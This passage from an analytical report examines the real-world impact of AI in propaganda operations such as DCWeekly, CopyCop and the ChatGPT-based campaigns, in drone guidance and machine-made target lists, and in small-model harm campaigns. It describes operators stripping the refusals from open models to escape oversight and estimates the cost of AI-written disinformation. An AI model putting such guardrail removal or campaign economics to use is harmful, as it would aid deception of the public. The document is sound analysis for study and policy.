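In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later study, 2,782 participants rated the policy issues again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

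So AI still had an advantage after several months, but a very small one. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but nobody has yet tested this over such a long period. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their results but not most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with each person's change of opinion to train a more persuasive model.

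### DCWeekly before and after AI

Propaganda websites mostly publish articles rather than hold conversations. DCWeekly, part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news site. Until September 2023 it copied articles from partisan American sites and the Russian state channel RT, changing little more than the name of the publication. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media to suit the site's politics. The date of the change is known because notes from the model sometimes appeared in the published text, including one that identified it as GPT-3.

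In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 of the site's articles from before and after the switch. Daily output rose 2.4-fold. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they compared the new output with the busier period before that. They couldn't rule out other changes at the site as a cause of the increase, and they don't know what the site cost to run.

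They also measured how widely each article ranged over 28 topics, using entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article devoted to topic i, and H is higher when an article covers more topics more evenly. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though Wack and colleagues call it almost twice as high.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from the two periods. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was within the margin of error, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore added about nothing to the persuasiveness of each article, but it helped the operators by letting them publish more.

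More articles don't necessarily bring more readers. Wack and colleagues think the site ran rewritten news mainly to look genuine, so that it could also carry more than a dozen invented stories. One of these, which the operators had crafted with care, accused President Zelensky of buying luxury yachts and spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress.

### CopyCop's private models

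DCWeekly shared infrastructure with a larger network of fake news sites known as CopyCop or Storm-1516. In 2024 the network published over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. In 2025 it set up at least 300 more sites, aimed mainly at France, Germany and the United States.

By then CopyCop had apparently stopped depending on American AI companies. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the network very likely generates its articles on its own servers, using versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the trained refusals removed. The most likely candidates have 8 billion parameters, as did the model in the persuasion experiments. Recorded Future, a security company, thinks the network's operator is John Mark Dougan, a former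 Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow, and that Russian military intelligence helped pay for the servers. Dougan denies any links to the Russian government.

There is fairly good evidence that CopyCop runs private models. Dougan has spoken publicly about using an uncensored Llama model, and a television interview showed software for running models locally. The evidence about which model the network runs is weaker, because Recorded Future chose the candidates largely for their popularity. It's also unclear whether CopyCop has trained its own model. Dougan said the Russian state news agency TASS had received a request for articles to use in fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that the training took place. The network may be using models that other people modified and published, a division of labour that Tse and colleagues describe.

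Using private models improved CopyCop's independence more than its quality. No company can close its account or read its requests, but its sites have published model replies requesting clearer instructions. Recorded Future thinks the private models limit the network, because removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. Small models have improved a lot since then, so this weakness may be temporary.

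The network's costs are unknown, but the writing must be very cheap. Fort gives a price of $0.11 per million tokens for GPT-OSS-20b. At that price, if each article took 2,000 tokens to read and rewrite, the network's 19,000 monthly articles would cost about $4 in total. Even a hundred times that would be far less than one employee's salary.

Very little of this text reaches readers. In June 2024, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found that AI-written articles on the network had received little or no amplification on social media. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future identified in 2025, only six had carried one of the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media, and the rest recycled other people's news.

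The invented stories get far more views. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*, counted 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and February 2026, which drew 274 million views on X. The average was about 8 million views per claim, but the totals varied widely. One story based on forged emails drew 20.4 million of the 29 million views that the first four claims of 2026 received.

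These stories spread through pro-Russian influencers and anonymous accounts on X. One fabricated video got 4 million views across 4,300 posts, and a single post by a pro-Kremlin account reached 1.8 million in a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025). Since July 2025 the network has also repeatedly copied the names and logos of real news outlets. According to Huet and colleagues' figures, the average claim drew about 8 million views in each half of 2025, so total views rose because there were more claims.

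AI helps with the invented stories too. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. None of these figures measures a change in opinion. The same person can watch a video several times, and some people share a story to mock it.

### Russian and Iranian campaigns on ChatGPT

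On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two further operations. The Russian one worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its staff ran a fake research centre and hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The staff used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to prompt official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

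But the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, not to make such forgeries, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish news story about one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI called this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found because a politician had responded in public. They could have tricked the schools without AI. The operatives also took credit for some events they hadn't caused, so their reports are a poor guide to what they achieved.

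The Iranian operation relied more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Across the campaigns it examined, OpenAI likewise found that stories placed in established outlets reached more people than fake accounts did. Neither source on OpenAI's findings gives the cost of these campaigns or any measured effect on opinion.

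OpenAI says the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". This seems fair for the Russian one, but Darren Linvill, who worked on the DCWeekly study, thinks AI did more for the Iranians, because their articles read naturally enough for real outlets to publish. He says a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with that a few years ago.

### Why a paid experiment differs from an online audience

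In the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a model and required at least two exchanges. Nobody else was competing for their attention. Online, a campaign first has to get people to notice a message from a stranger and then keep them interested. Its total effect on opinion is roughly

people contacted × share who have a full conversation × average change in opinion

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot contacts a million people and one in a thousand has a full conversation with it. A small model that moves each of those people 9 points would produce 9,000 points of change in total, less than a hundredth of a point for each person contacted. A frontier model that moves each of them 14 points would produce 14,000. But if one person in a hundred had a full conversation with the small model, it would produce 90,000. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point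 about real media, where the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, has argued since 2024 that AI propaganda depends on distribution. He told LAist that an operation can generate content but will struggle if it lacks "the distribution systems to land it in front of people" in a credible way. The company's later cases mostly support this. OpenAI reported that posts on X from one Iranian campaign in 2025 typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres and finds no evidence of "meaningful breakout beyond its own activity".

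Some operations try to gain an audience's trust by using real experts' names. One Russian campaign invented an Israel-based research institute and listed real experts as affiliates. Three of them had worked for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and had never heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, but not to write the material on its website. They seem to have copied much of that material from other people's academic work.

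A working distribution network doesn't guarantee readers. A Serbia-based site called REST Media promoted itself through the Storm-1516 network for a long time, but most of its articles had fewer than a thousand views, according to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*. The site closed in March 2026.

### Whether AI personas could build their own audience

The counterargument is that distribution was scarce partly because it took so many people. Before the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 staff to publish almost 1,000 items a week, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Much of that labour went into running fake personas and replying to real users. If a cheap model can do this for thousands of accounts at once,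 some of them might gain their own followings, and the operator would no longer need to rely on other people's. A small private model would suit this work because the messages are short.

CopyCop's 19,000 articles a month come to more than four times the Internet Research Agency's weekly output, yet hardly anyone shared them. But those were web pages that people had to visit, unlike accounts that take part in conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI could help overcome the shortage of human workers for personalised influence campaigns and scams. They also cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Legitimate campaigns often have voters' phone numbers, so a shortage of staff may be a bigger problem for them than reach.

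In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the company Alethea, says AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns. The number of messages may also have an effect of its own, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* starts from this well-established finding and considers what happens when AI rewords one message for many accounts.

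The largest recorded audience for this kind of material belongs to a group of more than two dozen YouTube channels with AI-generated presenters. They published political commentary that looked like news and occasionally included invented events. Together they had nearly two billion views and close to two million subscribers, according to DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026). Cheap AI content can therefore attract a very large audience without a famous name behind it, so distribution is not always the main obstacle. However, the channels seem to have wanted views more than political influence and could publish whatever was popular, whereas a propagandist has to push a particular message, including to people who don't want to hear it.

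Iran's seven invented journalists are better evidence that AI personas can win the trust of people who already have an audience. But the operation maintained those few identities carefully, and people ignored its mass-produced comments. It is hard to find a public example of a large fleet of AI personas that built a real following and measurably changed opinions. Such a fleet could exist without AI companies knowing if it ran on private models. CopyCop's own models left notes in the articles that revealed the use of AI, but a more careful operator with a better small model would make fewer of these mistakes.

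## Target recognition on drones and machine-made target lists

"Automated targeting" covers two different uses of AI. On a drone, a small vision model can track a vehicle on camera and steer the drone towards it. At a headquarters, software can search surveillance records and rank people or buildings as possible targets. The drone's model is highly specialised and cheap enough to lose on every flight. For target lists, the model may be easier to obtain than the data it needs, which few organisations other than governments can collect.

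### The last few hundred metres of a flight

Ukraine and Russia both attack with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using live video from the drone's camera. Both armies jam the radio link, and hills and buildings can block it as the drone descends. DroneXL (2026) cites a Times report that jamming causes roughly 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones to crash before reaching their targets.

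CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) describes how a guidance module keeps a drone on target even if it loses its radio link. The pilot flies to the area, finds the target on the screen and locks on to it. Software on the drone then follows the target from one video frame to the next and adjusts the flight. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle that passes through a shadow or behind trees. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says its neural networks still recognise the target in those conditions, according to the Kyiv Independent.

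The models used on drones are tiny. Ukraine's army is deploying models with millions of parameters, according to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), which argues against regulating AI by training compute. A model with 10 million parameters takes up about 20 megabytes, 1/300 the size of VibeThinker-3B. The computers on the drones are roughly 1/14 as powerful as an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip.

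In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) find that plain computer vision works better than more complex AI in a drone's final approach because it is faster and runs on cheaper hardware. A frontier model wouldn't fit on the drone, and a drone that relied on one in a data centre would again need a radio link. Drone makers therefore have to use small models, while hackers and propagandists may choose them to save money or avoid supervision.

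### Prices and hit rates

The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs about $50 to $100. In September 2025 the company and the drone maker Vyriy announced mass production of a drone with the module fitted, priced at 18,500 hryvnias. Litnarovych, writing for UNITED24 Media, converts this to $448. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) gives $382, but the exchange rate used elsewhere in the article also gives $448.

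Evidence on how often the drones hit their targets comes from soldiers and manufacturers. The first three rows of the table are from CSIS's interviews, the fourth is from the Kyiv Independent, and the last two are from UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

| Flights | Who supplied the figure | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap FPV missions | Frontline operators | 10–15% |
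| Highly skilled pilots | Frontline operators | 30–50% |
| Drones with guidance | Army and company interviewees | 70–80% |
| The Fourth Law's module, one brigade's preliminary results | The company | 80%, up from 20% |
| The same module, trial launches | Not given | 10 of 10 |
| The same module, another brigade's first 20 combat uses | The brigade | About 50% |

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. With only 20 uses, a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The second brigade's result therefore suggests a real improvement over ordinary missions, but it doesn't support the company's figure of 80%. Ukrainska Pravda also reports that units earn extra points towards new equipment for each confirmed strike with the module. This gives them more reason to record successes than failures.

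It is also unclear which flights the figures count. A drone's overall chance of success is

P(hit) = P(pilot locks on) × P(hit after locking on)

The module mainly improves the second of these. If 40% of drones were lost before the pilot could lock on, to use an invented figure, even perfect guidance could not raise the overall hit rate above 60%. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports this kind of problem. Russia had placed jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, and pilots struggled to stay connected after launch. A Ukrainian developer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". An 80% hit rate may therefore leave out the drones that never got close enough to lock on.

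But the module is so cheap that a much smaller improvement would justify it. The average cost of the drones used for each hit is

price of one drone ÷ hit rate

DroneXL puts the module's price at about $70, so the same drone without it would cost about $378. At a 20% hit rate, the army would spend $1,890 on these drones per hit. With the guided drone, it would spend $560 per hit at an 80% hit rate, or $896 at 50%. The guided drone would break even at a 24% hit rate. These figures exclude crews and munitions.

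AI guidance multiplies an ordinary operator's chance of a hit by about six and a highly skilled pilot's by about two, based on the midpoints of CSIS's ranges. Operators can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. The Forbes writer David Hambling judged in early 2025 that human pilots were still better than the AI, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). CSIS's interviewees expect the guidance to hit a tank, but not at the tank's weakest point.

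A fair measure of uplift also compares AI guidance with the alternatives. Since 2024 both armies have flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These drones need no AI, and radio jamming doesn't affect them. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the armies turned to them partly because machine vision was not ready. The cable limits where a drone can go, so AI guidance still has advantages, but it improves less on a cable drone than on a jammed radio drone.

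### Russian drones and the spread of guidance

Russia used machine vision in combat before Ukraine did, introducing it on the Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023 with mixed results. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither country was using AI drones at scale. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones it built that year.

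That conclusion is now out of date. Trench Art, a blog about the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on Ukraine's short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on its longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot saying that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank would have been impossible without AI guidance. Yet Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Ukraine's defence technology agency Brave1, says in Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets keeps falling. Both accounts can be true if jamming and other defences are improving faster than the drones.

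In most of these systems, a person still picks the target. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Some Russian designs appear to go further. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a Russian drone that flies in groups of up to six and reportedly selects its own targets, without an operator approving the strike. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in tests.

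Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones used on Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets, because autonomous guidance can also mean flying to a preset location without satellite navigation.

### The Zhousidun images

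Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* that because anyone can download a good vision model, armies increasingly differ in the data they have for training one. In August 2023 the team found a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun on a public website. It contained 608 photographs and satellite images of American and allied warships, mostly destroyers. Someone had drawn boxes around the radars and missile launchers, whereas academic researchers nearly always label whole ships. The account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, but the team couldn't tell whether the dataset came from a military project or an ambitious student.

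They trained a standard open-source detector on the images, then tested it on computer-generated views of an American destroyer at sea. The overall score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when a model finds every component with no false alarms.

| Test images | Overall score | Components found | Detections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhousidun's own test set | 0.926 | Not given | Not given |
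| Generated, all angles | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| Generated, oblique angles | 0.49 | 31% | 86% |
| Generated, near-overhead angles | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

The model would find about 26 of 100 radars and launchers shown from all angles, and would raise about 4 false alarms. Gupta and colleagues think militaries would be unlikely to field it. Some of the drop may come from the difference between generated images and photographs, but the training data was also poor. The satellite images were low-quality Google Earth screenshots, and more computing power could not have restored the missing detail. Gupta and colleagues believe adding a small number of real drone images could produce a powerful detector, but they report no test of this.

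Gupta and Reddie cite Zhousidun as a military danger that limits on computing power would miss. It shows that such a detector takes little computing to train, but it is a weak example of a working weapon. Cheung found a Chinese military paper on a model for recognising targets at sea, and that model had at least reached simulated operations.

Ukraine's experience is better evidence for the value of data. Its defence ministry's Avengers team, which began as a group of volunteers, first trained models on footage from roadside cameras. When the fighting moved away from the main roads, those models became much less useful. The team then built a large collection of consistently labelled drone footage and a separate test set that included camouflaged and half-hidden vehicles. It found that several small models, each trained on one type of footage, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive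 model.

Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles, also depends on fresh data. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the model. An outsider can copy the software for such systems far more easily than they can get a steady supply of new examples. Common vehicles are an exception, and CSIS describes one Ukrainian company that used open-source data to train a model to recognise tanks, trucks, artillery and infantry.

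### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known machine-made target lists come from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to attack and one called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published their accounts in April 2024.

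According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90% were correct, and the army then approved wide use of the list. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

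If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such membership. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so the system would have wrongly marked about one in 600 of those who weren't militants. That error rate would be excellent for most classifiers, but it still produces thousands of mistakes when applied to so many people, just as a good flaw detector raises many false alarms in a large codebase. The officers said the people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name.

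The time spent on review matters as much as the error rate. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A person approves every strike in both cases, but an officer who spends only 20 seconds on each name has little chance of noticing a mistake.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target was allowed under international law and the army's own rules. The officers and the army therefore disagree mainly about whether those checks took place. No outside body has audited the system, and the 90% figure comes from the officers' description of an internal check.

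The Gospel's reported advantage is speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in a 2023 interview that analysts used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. The daily figure counts recommended targets and doesn't measure how many were correct. Kochavi said the army attacked about half of them.

Israel has not published the size or cost of either system. A model that ranks people from a table of records can be small, and a competent student could train one. Israel's main advantage was years of detailed surveillance of an entire population, and without such records Lavender's software could not produce a useful list.

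### General models in American targeting

The United States began with specialist computer vision models in Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite images. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in one American unit correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and under 30% in snow. The army still valued Maven because it could search far more images than people could.

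These systems then began to include general language models. Late in 2024 Anthropic began offering Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, the company that builds Maven's main software. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets for strikes on Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post's sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has published an error rate for this work.

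Claude, a language model, can read reports, compare sources and answer an analyst's questions. This work requires broad ability, and a headquarters has the computers and connections to run such a model. Small vision models, like those on drones, still detect objects such as tanks in images.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the declaration two to one in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel decision unlawful the month before. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

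Anthropic's conditions would not have affected most of the targeting described above. They didn't rule out suggesting targets for a person to approve, and a drone can be guided without Claude. But the dispute gives governments a reason to prefer models they can run themselves, because a company that can cut off a criminal's access to its model can also refuse an army. The company can do neither if the model's weights are open.

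### What armed groups and individuals could do with it

States have gained most from automated targeting so far. They can buy guided drones by the thousand, collect new footage every day and retrain their models when the enemy changes its camouflage. To build target lists, they can also use satellites, intercepted calls and their legal power to demand records. A smaller state can gain a great deal from drone guidance, as Ukraine has, because guidance modules are cheap and make up for a shortage of trained pilots.

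Armed groups already use drones widely. Islamic State dropped small munitions from modified commercial drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican cartels have since attacked rivals and police in similar ways. People flew those drones by remote control. Confirmed public cases of a non-state group using a drone that recognises its own target are hard to find.

In the nearest well-known case, a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that pro-government forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. The drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but the panel didn't establish that they had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. The forces had also received the drones from a state rather than developing them.

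Pilot skill seems to limit some groups. The newsletter Intelligence Online reported in 2025 that Ukraine's security service was investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined the country's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. A guidance system that operators can learn to use in a day would make such training less important. These systems were designed to overcome jamming, so they would help most against an army with strong jamming.

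Such a group would still need a reliable supply of drones and munitions, people to launch them within range, and a way to find targets. The software also has to suit the drone. Kostiuk and colleagues write that makers tune each module to a particular type of drone, and that soldiers cannot swap modules in the field. CSIS reports that adapting one company's system to a new drone takes several weeks to a month. Ukrainian makers encrypt their software, and one widely used system requires a code before each mission, so a captured module is hard to reuse. Enemies can copy the hardware within weeks but take much longer to reproduce the software.

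An individual has less to gain from guidance than an armed group, because its main benefit is overcoming jamming, and there is usually little jamming outside a war zone. Ordinary police work and controls on explosives also apply whatever software is on the drone. For both, the larger risk may be that a state supplies a finished weapon, because this removes most of the obstacles at once.

### The Geneva decision

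On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The agreement calls for countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises. The talks will continue until 2028.

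More than 100 countries had wanted new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. The Science Diplomat reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, so it also opposed a binding treaty.

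During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Negotiators will have to decide what counts as control. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would exclude Ukraine's usual guidance modules, because the pilot selects the target, but would cover the Russian drone that reportedly selects its own.

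Rules written only for weapons would probably not cover Lavender either, because it recommends people as targets and does not attack them. Such rules could therefore miss a system whose human reviewer spends 20 seconds on each name. Compliance would also be hard to verify. A drone that waits for a pilot to choose a target can carry the same camera and computer as one that selects targets automatically, so an inspector would have to examine the software, which the maker can change with an update.

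## Specialist models and frontier systems compared

Most rules for advanced AI apply only to very large models, because lawmakers have used training compute as a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A specialist model that steers a drone or disguises malware falls far below the compute limits in these rules. Some researchers see this as a serious gap, while others think the largest models deserve most of the attention because new abilities appear in them first.

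### Harmful campaigns on old chips

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, makes the most detailed case that small models, defined as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, are the neglected danger. Puri took scores for over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged six tests of skills such as reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The number of parameters a model needed to average 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year, probably the year to about May 2025.

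The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%, so 35% was a middling score. Puri also warns that some developers tune their models to do well on such tests. Another weakness is that Puri took, for each score, the 25th percentile of size among all the models that had reached it. This figure falls when people upload more small models, even if none is better than before. But the direction of the trend is clear, and it agrees with Epoch AI's finding on models that run on a consumer graphics card.

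Puri then estimated the computing needed to repeat four kinds of harmful campaign with small models.

| Campaign | Case it was based on | Output required |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A 2015 fraud that cost Ubiquiti Networks over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails in 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts in 15–30 days |
| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images of real people | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |
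| Voice cloning | Telephone scams | A spoken reply within 1–2 seconds |

Puri measured the work involved on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for extra tasks such as researching a victim. Ten V100s would provide more computing power than even the raised estimates require. Puri says such a system would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay.

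The figure for text is easy to check. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 30B model writing 100,000 posts of 100 tokens needs

2 × 30 billion × 100,000 × 100 = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

A V100 can perform about 15 trillion operations a second. At full speed it would finish the computation for this campaign in 11 hours, and at a tenth of that speed in less than five days. One old chip is therefore enough if the operator compresses the model to fit in its memory.

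The simulation measures how much a model can write, but not whether anyone would believe it. Puri assumes that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, and concedes that this is "not totally proven". The support for this assumption varies. In studies that Puri cites, people recognised fake faces and voices made by small models only about 60% of the time. For phishing, Puri relies on a test of Claude 3.5, a much larger model, and on a public ranking in which several open models under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5. But a model can rank higher because people prefer its answers, without being any better at phishing.

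Two of the original campaigns, the Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit posts, needed no language model and predate any that could have done the writing. A small model would have saved their operators some work, but they evidently had enough labour without it. The phishing simulation assumes that the attacker already controls the necessary company email accounts, which may be harder to get than the text.

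DeepNude is a better example of a small specialist model that added to harm. It did something few people could have done by hand at that scale. Users downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies stayed online after the original was gone.

### Why regulators count computing

Gupta and Reddie trace the neglect of small models to what they call the "LLM Mirage", the belief that danger to national security grows with the computing used to train a language model. Researchers had found that language models improve predictably as developers add computing, data and parameters. Computing was also a convenient measure for regulators, because they can count chips and license their sale but can't easily measure what someone intends to do with a model.

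Gupta and Reddie argue that policy gradually came to focus on the limit on computing instead of the harm it was meant to prevent. In January 2025, the American government published a framework restricting exports of advanced chips and model weights. Within four months, a new administration said it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025, it allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie say that because no one had defined the danger precisely, officials never had to show that these changes were safe.

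This is a convincing account of why the policy was unstable, but governments also reverse policies with clear aims. The evidence that dangerous models fall below the limits is also mixed. Ukraine's tiny drone models support the argument directly. Gupta and Reddie's other examples include DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which Chinese companies trained on chips that the export rules allowed. Those are large general models, so they show that chip controls have gaps but provide little evidence about small specialist models.

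Training compute can be a useful guide to how dangerous large models are even if it is a poor guide for small ones. Gupta and Reddie's argument does not rule out that the most heavily trained models are also among the most dangerous.

### What a frontier system adds

A serious attack involves many different jobs, which gives general models an advantage over a specialist that does only one. Frontier systems are also much better at recovering from setbacks, which matters more in longer projects.

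Suppose a model succeeds at each step with probability *s* and recovers from a failed step with probability *r*. Its chance of finishing *n* steps is

(s + (1 − s) × r)ⁿ

On a 20-step task, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and never recovers from a failure finishes about 12% of the time. A model with the same first-try success rate that recovers from 80% of its failures finishes about 67% of the time. A specialist has usually practised a single kind of step and may have no other approach to try when it fails. For example, the 4B model that Normann and colleagues trained for Linux attacks usually failed on the one family of weaknesses they had left out of its training.

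Specialist models also depend on stronger models. A distilled model can't be the first to have an ability, and even Avery and FutureHouse, who relied largely on automatic checks, started with general models that someone else had paid to train. Better general models give specialist builders a better starting point and can write much of the training code.

Refusals and account bans reduce frontier models' advantage in practice. For a task that both kinds of model can do, a private specialist model may be more useful.

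### How cheaper training spreads abilities

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile the two cases. They describe a model's performance *p* as depending on the money *i* that a developer spends on training compute:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The function fₕ converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function fₐ converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. The computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Gains of both kinds reduced the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

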